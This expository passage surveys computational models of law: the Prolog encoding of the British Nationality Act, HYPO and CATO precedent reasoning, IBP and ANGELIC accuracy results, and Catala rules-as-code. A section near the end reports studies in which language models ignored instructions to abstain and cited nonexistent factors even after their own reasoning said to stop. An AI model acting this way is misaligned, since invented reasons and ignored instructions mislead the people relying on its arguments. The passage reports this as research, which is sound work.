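Prolog had no direct way to express the inner kind of negation, so Sergot and colleagues replaced it with a condition that the program could try to prove. To show that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent, the program must identify both the father and the mother and establish that neither qualifies. If the baby meets the section's other conditions, the two encodings compare as follows:

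| What is known about the parents | Both negations as failure | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither parent is known | Not a citizen | Citizen |
| The mother does not qualify, and the father is unknown | Not a citizen | Citizen |
| One parent qualifies | Citizen | Citizen |
| Both are known, and neither qualifies | Not a citizen | Not a citizen |

The encodings differ only when a parent is unknown, which is the situation Parliament wrote the section for. A tester who used only files with two named parents would never notice the mistake. The faulty program's reasons would still be faithful, since it would have refused the baby for lack of a proven parent. One advantage of a readable trace over a bare verdict is that a lawyer who read it could see at once that the Act does not require that proof.

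The repair was incomplete. To establish that a known mother does not qualify, the program would have to rule out every way she might have become a citizen, and there were too many to write out. So once both parents have been identified, it asks the user. If the parents turned up years later and neither qualified, the program would have to withdraw its conclusion that the child was a citizen, but Sergot and colleagues could find no provision in the Act for taking the child's citizenship away. Formalizing a statute can reveal gaps like this. When they demonstrated the program to the Home Office in January 1984, officials who had worked on the Act saw that formalization could help with drafting.

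The way a programmer encodes a negation also determines who is disadvantaged by an incomplete file. Suppose Adler's file contains nothing about the other people at her address. She meets the third condition if the programmer has written it as "not [another adult lives here]" and used negation as failure, but fails it if the programmer has written it as "lives alone" and requires evidence. A lawyer would call this the burden of proof. The heating statute does not assign it, so the programmer would be settling a legal question, perhaps without realizing it.

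### Good character

The Act also leaves phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" undefined. Sergot and colleagues found that the program reaches these phrases only after it has broken every defined term down into its conditions. They preferred the simplest approach, which is to assume that the vague term applies and state that assumption in the answer. The program would then conclude that someone is a citizen if he is of good character. It could also use rules of thumb drawn from past cases, but these might not cover a new case, and the group left them out.

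The other simple option is to ask the user, as the program does for dates and birthplaces. A conditional answer leaves the open question visible in the verdict, but once a user has typed "yes", the trace lists a man's good character as an established fact. It does not show why the user gave that answer, just as Adler's printout did not show why the clerk picked a week in November. According to COHUBICOL, only courts and tribunals can settle with authority what terms like "good character" mean, so a user's reading may turn out to be legally wrong. The legal scholar Philip Leith went further and attacked the idea that a statute contains clear rules before anyone has interpreted them.

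The program also takes an official's discretionary decision as a given. One provision normally requires a period of twelve months, but the Secretary of State may extend it to six years in special circumstances. The program has one rule for the normal case and another with the added condition that the Secretary of State has decided to allow the longer period. The trace could report that he decided this, but not his reasons.

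Bench-Capon gives an example of how far extra rules can clarify a vague term. In British social security law at the time, a late claim failed unless the claimant had "good cause" for the delay. Case law established that being confined to the house by illness was good cause, unless the claimant lived with someone who could reasonably have sent the claim in. A twelve-year-old might be expected to post a letter, but not a three-year-old. A programmer can write all of this down as rules, but they would not settle the case of a claimant who lives with a six-year-old.

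Many decisions never reach such a point. Bench-Capon describes a British government system that forecast people's retirement pensions from their records of work and contributions, and handled more than 300,000 cases a year. The rules were complicated, and clerks tended to overlook the rarer ones, but whether a rule applied was seldom in doubt. Cases involving work abroad were harder, and people handled those instead. The system paid for itself in less than a year. According to Rissland, Ashley and Loui, in *AI and Law*, government agencies were using systems based on executable models of statutes by the mid-1990s, especially in the Netherlands and Australia.

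The Latent Damage Adviser, a second system that Bench-Capon discusses, shows that a program's rules can lead to conclusions its maker did not foresee. It guided lawyers through the law on damage that comes to light late, and left them to answer any question that called for legal judgment. Philip Capper, the expert whose knowledge went into it, was sometimes surprised by its conclusions but decided on reflection that they were right.

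For larger bodies of law, designers must decide whether the program should contain the rules in the law itself or those in the manual officials use to apply it. Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, in *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law* (1987), admit that the nationality project had used some makeshift solutions, and report on an attempt to formalize the law on Supplementary Benefit, a British payment for people with too little to live on. The Act and its regulations filled about 600 pages. The clerks who decided claims had no formal legal training and worked from an official manual about as long. The department amended the manual separately, so nothing guaranteed that it agreed with the law.

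A program based on the manual would give reasons from the manual rather than the statute. Bench-Capon and colleagues preferred to formalize the legislation first and then add separate rules for each group of users, such as clerks or people who advise claimants. If the heating office used this approach, it could label the three-night limit in Adler's case as guidance. Bench-Capon and colleagues admitted that the added rules might in practice overwhelm the formalized legislation that all users share.

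### A rule without its reasons

If an official types "how" until he reaches section 1(1), and then wants to know why the children of settled parents should be citizens, the program can't show him anything more. William Clancey had raised this problem with MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections. MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in a 1984 book on the project, one of the developers, Edward Shortliffe, had added a command that displayed the LISP code of the rule behind the program's current question. The team realized that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor.

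Clancey joined the project in January 1975 and was soon puzzled by a rule that told the program not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under seven. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he recalls writing an essay that April about why such a simple rule was so hard to understand. Tetracycline can permanently stain teeth that are still forming, but the rule contained only an age and a drug. Another rule recommended combining two antibiotics without recording that each makes the other more effective against a serious infection.

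*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey 1981; journal version 1983) explains that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case because he can reason about its justification. If tetracycline were the only drug that could save a child's life, a doctor would prescribe it even though it would stain the child's teeth. MYCIN could print the rule accurately but would have no basis for making an exception. Clancey noticed this limitation when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach students, who need to know more about a rule than its wording.

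The objection has less force in law than in medicine. The tetracycline rule is only as good as the pharmacology behind it, whereas section 1(1) binds an official because Parliament enacted it. As Bench-Capon points out, an explanation in terms of the statute is already an acceptable legal argument. The official cannot set section 1(1) aside just because a case is unusual. But to decide whether a vague term applies, he needs to know what the rule is for. Whether a six-year-old in the house defeats a claim of good cause depends on why the law excuses late claims, and whether Adler would count as living alone with a different carer each week depends on why Parliament wanted to help people who live alone.

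One response is to give the program a model of the part of life that the law regulates, so that it can work out such answers itself. McCarty favoured this approach. Bench-Capon doubts that it is practical for cases like the late claim, where the program would need a model of how children mature and perhaps of how far away the post box is. Attaching a written justification to each rule takes much less work. In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues regarded these justifications as objective documentation of why a rule was correct, but by 1993 he was calling them "post-hoc design rationales", which help later readers to see why someone wrote a rule and to improve it, but do not prove it right.

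The program doesn't use such a note to compute a verdict, so the note is not faithful by construction, even when it is attached to a program that is. Someone could write the note years later to defend a rule adopted for other reasons, and every verdict would stay the same.

A trace can hide choices that the programmers made. When the nationality program concludes that an abandoned baby is a citizen, it gives the day the baby was found as the date of citizenship and cites section 1(2). The Act does not specify that date. Sergot and colleagues chose it because nobody can be expected to know exactly when an abandoned baby was born. They explain this in their article, but an official who typed "how" would see the date next to the section number, with no sign that the programmers had supplied it.

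## How do systems that reason from precedents reach a verdict?

The nationality program does not define phrases such as "good character", and courts decide what they mean case by case. In some fields of law, lawyers have little to rely on except past cases. Under American trade secrets law, for example, a company can sue a rival for misappropriating its secret information, but whether the information was secret enough, or the rival's methods bad enough, depends largely on how courts have treated similar facts. Lawyers argue these disputes by comparing them with decided cases, and since the 1980s researchers have written programs that do the same.

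### Arguing both sides

*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes HYPO, a program that generates arguments in trade secrets disputes from a store of precedents. Its final version held 33 cases and compared them along 13 *dimensions*, which are ways the facts can be better or worse for the plaintiff. One dimension, which applies only if the plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders, is the number of outsiders it told. The more it told, the weaker its claim. HYPO uses the facts of a new case to determine which dimensions apply and where the case lies on each.

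Ashley and Rissland demonstrate the program on the facts of a real dispute, *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*. Crown had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and accused Kawneer of using Crown's secrets to build a competing product. But Crown had sold its packs to five shops and disclosed details to a third party and to Kawneer.

HYPO ranks precedents by the dimensions they share with the new case. One precedent is more "on point" than another if it shares every dimension the other shares and at least one more. If each shares a dimension the other doesn't, neither ranks higher, even if one shares more dimensions overall. A dispute can therefore have several closest precedents, some won by plaintiffs and some by defendants.

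The program then produces an argument in three turns, or "plies". For Crown's dispute, they run as follows.

1. Kawneer cites *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, in which plaintiffs lost after disclosing their secrets to outsiders.
2. Crown distinguishes *Midland-Ross*, because that plaintiff had told 100 outsiders and Crown told only a handful. Crown also cites *Data General*, in which the plaintiff won despite having told 6,000.
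3. Kawneer distinguishes *Data General*, because those 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's outsiders had not.

HYPO can also change a fact and run the argument again. If Crown's outsiders had promised confidentiality, *Data General* would share two dimensions with the dispute and Kawneer's precedents only one, so Crown would have the closest case. This resembles the counterfactual test, but the change affects only the strength of the arguments and not a verdict, because HYPO does not reach one. Ashley and Rissland regard reasoning from cases as adversarial by nature and write that "there seldom is one right answer", but they report that the court in the real dispute cited *Midland-Ross*, the precedent HYPO had picked for the defence.

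### What CATO changed

In the 1990s, Ashley and Vincent Aleven built CATO, a program for teaching law students to argue from cases. It replaced HYPO's dimensions with *factors*, recurring patterns of fact that each favour one side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26, 13 for each side. For example, F6 favours the plaintiff because the plaintiff took security measures. F16 favours the defendant because someone could learn the secret by taking the product apart, or "reverse-engineering" it.

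A factor is either present or absent, so a case is represented as a set of factors and an outcome. This makes cases easy to compare, but one of Crown's arguments can no longer be expressed, because CATO's factor for disclosures to outsiders, F10, would apply equally to a plaintiff who had told five people and one who had told 100. A person reads each case and decides which factors it contains, and CATO has no access to the facts themselves.

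Students had to learn which differences between two cases help them. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, give a formal definition in CATO's style. A *distinction* is either

- a factor that favours the precedent's winner and is missing from the new case, or
- a factor that favours the precedent's loser and is present only in the new case.

Any other difference leaves the comparison as strong as before or makes it stronger. CATO also groups its factors under more abstract headings, which shows students how much a distinction matters. Suppose a plaintiff won a precedent in which the defendant had bribed an employee, and the defendant in the new case lied to get the information. The new defendant can point out that there was no bribe, but the plaintiff can downplay this difference because bribery and deception are both improper ways to obtain a secret.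 If the precedent's plaintiff had guarded its secret and the new plaintiff did not, the new case may have no comparable factor, and the defendant can emphasize the difference.

HYPO and CATO present arguments for both sides but, as Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon note in *Factors, Issues and Values*, leave any decision to the user. A judge could find for either Crown or Kawneer and copy that side's argument into her opinion, whatever had actually persuaded her. A judge like Hutcheson, who started from a hunch, could easily have used HYPO to rationalize it. HYPO's arguments become a decision procedure only if something in the system chooses between them.

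### When nobody can distinguish the precedent

The simplest way to choose is to let a precedent decide the new case when the losing side has no distinction to point to. Let a precedent won by the plaintiff contain the pro-plaintiff factors P₀ and the pro-defendant factors D₀, and let the new case contain P and D. The plaintiff must win the new case if

P₀ ⊆ P and D ⊆ D₀

A precedent that the plaintiff won decides a new case for the plaintiff only if the new case has all of the precedent's pro-plaintiff factors and no pro-defendant factors that the precedent lacked. For a precedent that the defendant won, the same rule applies with the sides reversed. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning. If the plaintiff won on weaker facts, a plaintiff with stronger facts should also win.

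The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) gives the factors of two real precedents, *Yokana* and *American Precision*. One passage swaps their outcomes, but Ashley and Rissland also list *Yokana* as a win for the defendant. The table adds two invented cases.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yokana* | Ex-employee brought materials along (F7) | Plaintiff told outsiders (F10); reverse-engineerable (F16) | Defendant won |
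| *American Precision* | F7; defendant knew the information was confidential (F21) | F16 | Plaintiff won |
| Valve case | F7; F21; plaintiff took security measures (F6) | F16 | Forced for the plaintiff |
| Pump case | F7; F21 | F10; F16 | Not forced |

The valve case contains both factors that favoured the plaintiff in *American Precision*, and the defendant has nothing new to set against them. In the pump case, the defendant can distinguish *American Precision* because this plaintiff told outsiders, and the plaintiff can distinguish *Yokana* because this defendant knew the information was confidential. The *a fortiori* rule therefore gives no answer in the pump case, and a program that uses no other rule has to abstain.

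When the rule does give an answer, the reasons are faithful by construction, since the comparison with *American Precision* is the whole computation. The valve plaintiff wins because F7 and F21 are present and the defendant has no factor beyond F16. The program would reach the same verdict without the security measures. If nobody asked whether the plaintiff had talked to outsiders, F10 will be missing from the file and the program will treat it as absent, much as the nationality program does under its closed-world assumption.

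The rule also assumes that an extra factor can only help the side it favours. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues repeat a counterexample about Henry, who dislikes jogging in heat or in rain, but enjoys it when it is both hot and raining. Whoever defines the factors has to avoid such combinations.

Courts can also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which the plaintiff wins one case, but the defendant wins a later case that was stronger for the plaintiff. The two precedents can then require opposite verdicts in a third case, and the program needs another reason, such as the rank of the courts, to follow one over the other.

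The greatest practical difficulty is the number of cases like the pump case. With thirteen factors on each side, there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible combinations for each party, and more than 67 million for the two parties together. CATO had 148 precedents, each of which settles many of these combinations but nowhere near all of them.

### Binding a court to its reasons

A court may not need every factor in the winner's favour. In the *reason model*, which the philosopher John Horty developed and Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, refined, each precedent comes with a reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines this as the part of the winner's factors that the judge considered sufficient, given everything on the other side. If the plaintiff won for reason R, the decision ranks R above the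 defendant's factors D₀. It follows that

Z ≻ W whenever R ⊆ Z and W ⊆ D₀

where Z is any set of pro-plaintiff factors, W is any set of pro-defendant factors, and ≻ means "outweighs". A later court may decide as it likes, provided that its own ranking doesn't contradict an earlier one, so that two sets of factors each outweigh the other.

If the court in *American Precision* thought that the defendant's knowledge (F21) was enough on its own, then F21 outweighs F16, and any later plaintiff who has only F21 against F16 must win, even without an employee who brought something along (F7). If the court relied on F7 and F21 together, the precedent does not decide that later case. A precedent therefore decides more cases when its stated reason contains fewer factors.

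The model also constrains the pump case. Either side may still win, but earlier cases rule out certain reasons for the verdict. If the court finds for the defendant, it can rely on the disclosures to outsiders, but not on reverse-engineering alone, because that would rank F16 above F7 and F21 together, and *American Precision* ranked them the other way. If it finds for the plaintiff, it can't rely on the ex-employee's materials alone, because *Yokana* ranked the defendant's two factors above F7. Horty (2025) is a book-length treatment of this account, in which precedent restricts later courts but leaves them room to deal with new situations.

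However, someone has to interpret the precedent to identify R before a program can compare cases. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues object that the right subset may not be obvious, and that the model doesn't explain why a court would choose it. Lawyers look for the *ratio decidendi*, the legal ground for the decision, but it is often hard to find in an opinion and hard to translate into factors.

The reason that binds later courts is also the stated one, even if the judge had a different motive. If the judge in *American Precision* found for the plaintiff because the defendant was rude to him, but wrote that knowledge of confidentiality was enough, the model would still record F21 as his reason. Later verdicts could then follow faithfully from a rationalization. This may not be a defect, since later parties can plan around what a court wrote but not around its private motives. But the program's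 faithfulness to its own stated reasons doesn't show that the precedents it applies were decided for theirs.

### Deciding the cases that precedent leaves open

A court can't abstain, so researchers who wanted verdicts had to go beyond *a fortiori* reasoning. One method is to divide the dispute into issues. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley did this in IBP, short for Issue-Based Prediction. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) sets out the issues, which amount to the formula

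plaintiff wins = (valuable and kept secret) and ((confidential relationship and used) or improper means)

IBP compares factors and past cases only within each of the five issues, then combines the results by the formula. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues calculate that if each issue has three factors for each side, there are 2³ × 2³ = 64 possible match-ups per issue and 320 altogether, compared with 67 million for whole cases. A couple of hundred precedents can cover a good part of those 320. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Precedential Constraint*, argue that precedents should bind issue by issue regardless of this advantage, because doing so is closer to legal practice.

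Dividing the dispute into issues changes which factors are weighed against each other. In the pump case, F10 and F16 bear on whether there was a secret at all, while F7 and F21 bear on how the defendant behaved. A program that decided each issue for the side favoured by the factors on that issue would find that there was no secret, and the plaintiff would lose however badly the defendant had behaved. But the same program would have got *American Precision* wrong. The only factor bearing on secrecy in that case is F16, so the program would again have found no secret, yet the plaintiff won. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) observes that strict rules work near the top of such a structure, but that lower down, factors may have to be balanced against each other.

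IBP uses statistics to handle part of this problem. It measures how much each factor has raised the win rate of the side it favors in past cases, and it ignores an issue if only weak factors bear on it. The program can print a truthful account of this step, but "factors like this have seldom made a difference" is not the kind of reason a court would give, and a losing party could fairly ask what it has to do with the law.

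ANGELIC, a method developed at the University of Liverpool, puts all the layers into one structure. Each issue and each abstract heading has a condition for accepting it, and the program works upwards from the factors to the verdict. For example, "Misappropriated trade secret" holds if the information was a trade secret and the defendant misappropriated it. Designers study precedents when they write the conditions, but the program decides cases by applying rules, as the nationality program does. If its printout also cited a precedent, the citation would explain why somebody wrote the rule but would not be a step in the computation.

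Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues collected these results:

| Program | Cases | Right | Wrong | No verdict | Right, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPO, adapted to predict | 186 | 127 | 9 | 50 | 68% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method | 186 | 161 | 25 | 0 | 87% |
| IBP | 186 | 170 | 15 | 1 | 91% |
| ANGELIC approach, first version | 32 | 25 | 7 | 0 | 78% |
| ANGELIC approach, refined | 32 | 31 | 1 | 0 | 97% |

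HYPO has the lowest score because it abstained in 50 of the 186 cases. It was right in 93 percent of the other 136. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues calculate that tossing a coin in the 50 abstentions would raise its overall score to 82 percent, so a designer who cared only about accuracy would add the coin. The program would still print a three-ply argument in every case, but in those 50 the coin would be the only real ground for the verdict.

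IBP outscored the statistical method, which fits Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. But the margin was nine cases out of 186, and people had already turned each dispute into such features. The 97 percent for ANGELIC is weaker evidence than it looks, because its designers revised the program after reviewing the cases the first version got wrong, then scored it on the same 32 cases. The figure therefore measures how well rules can fit decisions the designers already knew. They used so few cases because most of the factor analyses behind the larger collection were not available to other researchers.

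Another approach ranks the purposes, or values, that the factors serve. Matthias Grabmair's VJAP, which Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues describe as a value-based argumentation system, builds arguments about how a decision would affect these values and learns numerical weights from past cases to trade them off. The arguments lead to a prediction only through these weights, so a faithful account of a VJAP verdict has to include both. A party who accepted every argument could still dispute the weights.

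### Who says which factors are present?

All of these programs except HYPO start from a list of factors, and in nearly every experiment a person made the list. This can take considerable judgment. In the case of Crown's power pack, the court accepted that an engineer might have had to disable a pack and examine it to discover the secrets inside. Almost anything can be reverse-engineered with enough time and skill, so the analyst has to decide how much effort is too much before giving the program a yes or no for factor F16 (reverse-engineerable).

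Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, accept this division of labour. They think matters of degree should be settled when someone assigns factors, and that precedent should constrain courts only after that. Their proposal keeps the logic of precedent simple, but it moves much of what Crown and Kawneer were arguing about to a stage for which the program gives no reasons. An analyst who wanted Kawneer to win could record F16, just as the clerk in Ruth Adler's case could choose a week in November, and the program would derive the result from that input.

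The choice can also affect measured accuracy. The Liverpool group later tested a version that allowed factors to be present to a degree. It misjudged two cases whose factors the group already suspected were wrong, and correcting those factors raised its accuracy to 97 percent. The corrections may well have been right, but anyone who revises factors after learning how a case came out can make almost any program look accurate, and the program's output will not show the revisions.

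Researchers have tried to have machines assign the factors. Brüninghaus and Ashley built a companion to IBP called SMILE, which looked for factors in the text of cases, but it performed much worse than IBP did with human-assigned factors. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) cites papers by Jack Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon on a hybrid design for the European Court of Human Rights. In it, a trained model reads the case and assigns the factors, and a hand-built knowledge model like ANGELIC's derives the verdict from them.

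The network that Namazov and colleagues trained on the same court's cases went straight from text to verdict, but a hybrid can give an applicant a reason for losing, such as that she had a lawyer at every stage. She can check that reason against her file and dispute it, even if nobody can explain how the trained model arrived at it. The model is still a black box, but it only does the classification, and its output is a list of claims that a lawyer can understand. It may still have assigned a factor on bad grounds, and Bench-Capon showed with an invented benefit that a high accuracy score is little evidence to the contrary.

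Large language models seem better suited to the task, since they were trained on a great deal of law. In a 2026 study, Zhang and Ashley looked for CATO's factors in the internal activations of three small open models. They used other language models to write nearly 8,000 short passages, most of them built around a single factor. They then fed the passages to the three models and trained simple classifiers on the activations. For every factor, the classifiers ranked passages with the factor above those without it almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

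However, a classifier that saw only the words and word pairs in each passage also did almost perfectly. The passages were worded so clearly that the test could not distinguish recognizing a legal pattern from recognizing its usual vocabulary. Real opinions mix many factors, and their vocabulary can mislead. For example, F16 means that someone could reverse-engineer the product and F25 means that the defendant did, but both kinds of case use much of the same vocabulary.

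### Language models as advocates

Language models can also write the arguments. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, asked eight models to write three-ply arguments in HYPO's style. Each task supplied a new case and two precedents as lists of factors, so classification was again done before the test began. A ninth model then extracted the factors each argument mentioned, for comparison with the lists.

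"Faithfulness" in their title means that an argument doesn't invent factors. It does not mean that the stated reasons produced anything. Their score is

1 − (factors wrongly attributed to a case) / (factors in the three lists)

and every model scored above 90 percent when there was a genuine argument to make. The models were less thorough. In the standard version of the task, they mentioned between 42 and 85 percent of the available factors, so an advocate who relied on the weakest of them would have left out more than half of the material.

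In the most revealing task, Zhang, Gray and colleagues gave the models 30 sets of cases in which the new dispute shared no factor with either precedent, and instructed them to report this and stop. GPT-4o did so 87 percent of the time, but three of the eight models never did. One model wrote in its visible reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, then reported two that did not exist. HYPO could not have made this mistake, because it arranges only precedents that share at least one dimension with the new case, and it can cite no others.

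These rates depend heavily on the setup. Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, ran a similar test with shorter lists of factors and found that GPT-4o working alone never stopped when it should have. With a basic prompt, none of the four models tested stopped more than 6 percent of the time, and a more careful prompt raised the best rate only to 18 percent. They then gave the same model a second role as a reviewer, which checked each draft against the lists and could halt the argument. With the reviewer, the models stopped in 13 to 88 percent of cases with no common factors, and in 73 to 92 percent of cases where there were common factors but the wrong side had won the precedents.

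An instruction to check is therefore weaker than a program that can't proceed without checking. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* shows the same contrast. Zhang and colleagues gave language models CATO's exercises, with 253 pairs of cases for each, and a small program worked out the correct answers from the formal definitions. All the models found every distinction between two cases. The models built for step-by-step reasoning were right 65 to 92 percent of the time when asked whether a particular distinction could be emphasized or downplayed. They gave exactly the right set 11 to 34 percent of the time when they had to find all the distinctions that could be emphasized and not downplayed.

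Those models were from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But there is little reason to use a language model for this step, because once the factors and headings are fixed, the small program gets every answer right by definition and its trace shows how. The language models' written reasoning was a poorer guide. GPT-5 did best on the exercise about a single distinction, where it wrote about 45 percent more reasoning, on average, when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

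## How is legislation written as executable code, and who interprets it?

Judges write their decisions in prose, and someone else has to extract the factors afterwards. A government drafts its own statutes, so it could also publish them in a form that a program can run. This is called *rules as code*. *Cracking the Code* (2020), an OECD working paper by Mohun and Roberts, proposes that governments create an official machine-usable version of their rules alongside the text that people read. The Imperial College group, by contrast, was outside government and translated the British Nationality Act two years after Parliament passed it.

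The phrase "legislation written as executable code" covers three arrangements, which differ in who writes the code and what legal force it has. Most often, an agency writes the code after the legislature has enacted the text. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes how this works in France. Lawyers in an agency's legal department turn the statute into a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers in another department turn the specification into code, often without looking at the statute. When the specification is unclear, the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers.

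Drafters can also write the text and the code together, before the legislature votes. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, quotes two advocates, de Sousa and Andrews, who want the text and code to influence each other as they develop. New Zealand tried this approach in its Better Rules programme. Finally, a legislature could enact the code itself, so that the program is the law and any prose is commentary. Diver notes that very few people who work on rules as code want this.

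When the OECD launched *Cracking the Code*, it pointed to New Zealand and France as early successes and listed experiments in Australia, Canada, Germany and Jersey. In July 2026, the OECD published a consultation on "law as code", which adds Japan and the Netherlands. It uses the term for executable versions of law already in force, which a state authorizes and shares with every agency, court and company that needs them. The state still codes the law after enactment, but does so once instead of leaving each agency to do it separately. The OECD keeps the text as the binding source, so the text prevails if the code conflicts with it.

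### A general rule and its exceptions

Catala is a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed with lawyers for writing legislation as executable code. One of their examples is section 121 of the US tax code, on home sales. A seller who has owned the home and lived in it for two of the last five years pays no tax on the profit. The next paragraph limits the untaxed profit to $250,000. A later one raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another removes the exemption for anyone who has used it in the past two years.

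Statutes often start with the general rule and add exceptions later. Programmers usually test for special cases first, so they have to rearrange a statute to code it, then retrace those changes whenever the legislature amends it. Programmers using Catala keep the statute's order. They copy each paragraph of law into the file and write its code directly underneath, ideally with a lawyer beside them.

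Suppose the statute behind Ruth Adler's heating allowance sets the amount in three articles. In slightly simplified Catala, they look like this:

```
Article 5. The allowance is €300.
    definition allowance equals €300

Article 6. For a claimant aged 80 or over, the allowance is €450.
    exception definition allowance
      under condition age >= 80 consequence equals €450

Article 7. For a claimant who heats with oil, the allowance is €400.
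    exception definition allowance
      under condition heats_with_oil consequence equals €400
```

The compiler, which turns this file into a working program, collects the scattered definitions of "allowance" into one expression of the form

⟨ exception₁, …, exceptionₙ | condition : general result ⟩

The program checks all the exceptions. If exactly one applies, its amount is the result. If none applies and the general rule's own condition is true, the program uses the general result. If two or more apply, the program stops and reports a conflict.

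| Claimant | Article 6 applies | Article 7 applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 71, heats with gas | No | No | €300 |
| Aged 71, heats with oil | No | Yes | €400 |
| Aged 82, heats with oil | Yes | Yes | Conflict, no amount |

The three articles don't settle what the 82-year-old should get. She could argue for €450 as the higher amount, or even for €550, on the view that old age adds €150 to the basic sum and oil heating adds €100. An official could argue for €400. In most programming languages, the order of the tests would decide the amount without anybody noticing. She would get €450 if the program tested age first and €400 if it tested heating first. The nationality program had a similar weakness, since the reason it gave depended on the order of its rules. Catala's error message shows the programmer which definitions clash and where they are.

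He can then remove the error by marking one article as an exception to the other. If article 7 overrides article 6, the woman gets €400. Catala can also print a log that links each value to the code and the place in the statute that produced it, and the log will correctly trace her €400 to article 7. But nothing in article 7 gives it priority over article 6. Whoever edited the file added that priority, and the letter she receives will probably not mention it.

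The treatment of exceptions can also mislead a careless programmer. Suppose he attaches the €15,000 income limit only to article 5, as a condition. A woman of 82 who heats with gas and has an income of €40,000 fails that condition but meets the one in article 6. Exactly one exception applies, so the program awards her €450 despite her income. The remedy is to determine entitlement in one step and the amount in another, as Merigoux and colleagues do for section 121.

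A program can also reach a case for which nobody has defined a result. Catala has no default for sums of money, so the program stops there too. But it treats a yes-or-no condition as false unless some rule makes it true, and Merigoux and colleagues take law to work the same way. The British rule on abandoned babies instead presumes that a baby has a qualifying parent until someone shows otherwise. A programmer could still write that rule in Catala, but would have to notice that it departs from Catala's default.

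Conflicts and gaps stop the program only when a claimant with the right combination of facts applies, which may be years after the code goes into service. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that looks for such cases in advance. It uses concolic execution, which means that it runs the program on an invented case, records which conditions were true, and has a solver construct another case that would take a different path. For example, the tool could construct the case of an 82-year-old with oil heating before any such person applied.

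### What coding French benefits revealed

To code even the opening sentence of section 121, Merigoux and colleagues had to clarify points that a reader might pass over. Catala has no built-in "year" because years vary in length, so they took the meaning of "2 years" from a regulation and wrote 730 days. They also had to establish whether someone must own the home and live in it during the same two years. The periods don't have to overlap, so the program stores them separately. After four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers, they had coded about 15 percent of the section.

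Merigoux and colleagues then coded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which depends on 27 articles of the Social Security Code, in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They ran test cases through their program and the French state's official online simulator, and the results matched. But when they read the simulator's source code, they found that it applied the income cap on these benefits to families with one child in the overseas territories, whom article L755-12 exempts. The test cases had presumably not included such a family. The simulator's maintainers corrected the mistake after the team reported it.

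The simulator belonged to OpenFisca, an open-source project for calculating taxes and benefits. OpenFisca's contributors write in Python, a general-purpose language that many programmers already know, and their file on family benefits had only 365 lines. Python has no special construct for a general rule with exceptions, so programmers have to arrange them themselves, and the code doesn't show when they have forgotten an exception. In a Catala file, article L755-12 would have appeared with no code beneath it.

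Catala has moved closer to official use since then. *Experience report* (2023) describes an attempt to replicate CRISTAL, the system the French family benefits agency uses to calculate housing benefits. The French tax authority, the DGFiP, has an online repository for a Catala version of the income tax. Staff use it to track open questions and mark those they have coded. The repository is evidence that the DGFiP is developing such a program, but not that the program already calculates anyone's tax bill.

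Merigoux and colleagues also produced a computer-checked proof that their method of compiling exceptions preserves the meaning of the Catala code. The proof rules out one source of error but doesn't show that the code matches the statute. Only a person who understands both can check that. Merigoux and colleagues tested whether lawyers could learn to do so by showing part of their section 121 code to 18 law students with no programming experience. They had planted an error in the code, a ≥ where there should have been a ≤ or the reverse. After ten minutes with the code and fifteen minutes of questions, seven students, including two who had spotted the error, said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law requires.

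Five of the seven students were willing to certify an incorrect program. Merigoux and colleagues still find the students' performance very encouraging given their two-hour course, and for beginners it may be. The students were French and knew little about American tax law, so lawyers working in their own field might do better.

### One phrase, two programs

Some mistakes in code are plain once someone points them out, like the missing exception in the simulator. In other cases, a statute supports two programs equally well. Suppose article 8 grants a €50 supplement to claimants who "heat with oil or are aged 80 or over and have an annual income below €12,000". The income limit may apply only to the over-80s or to everyone, so a programmer could write either

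A: oil or (age ≥ 80 and income < 12,000)

B: (oil or age ≥ 80) and income < 12,000

Program A grants the supplement to a 71-year-old man who heats with oil and has an income of €13,000, and program B refuses it. Each program can print its true reasons. Program B would print that his income is too high, which is exactly why it refused him. To challenge the refusal, he would have to realize, without help from the printout, that the sentence in the law can be read another way.

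The programmer may not realize it either. If he types the conditions into Python in the order the article lists them, without brackets, he gets program A, because Python groups "and" before "or". This rule, which the language's designers adopted for convenience, would then determine who gets a heating supplement.

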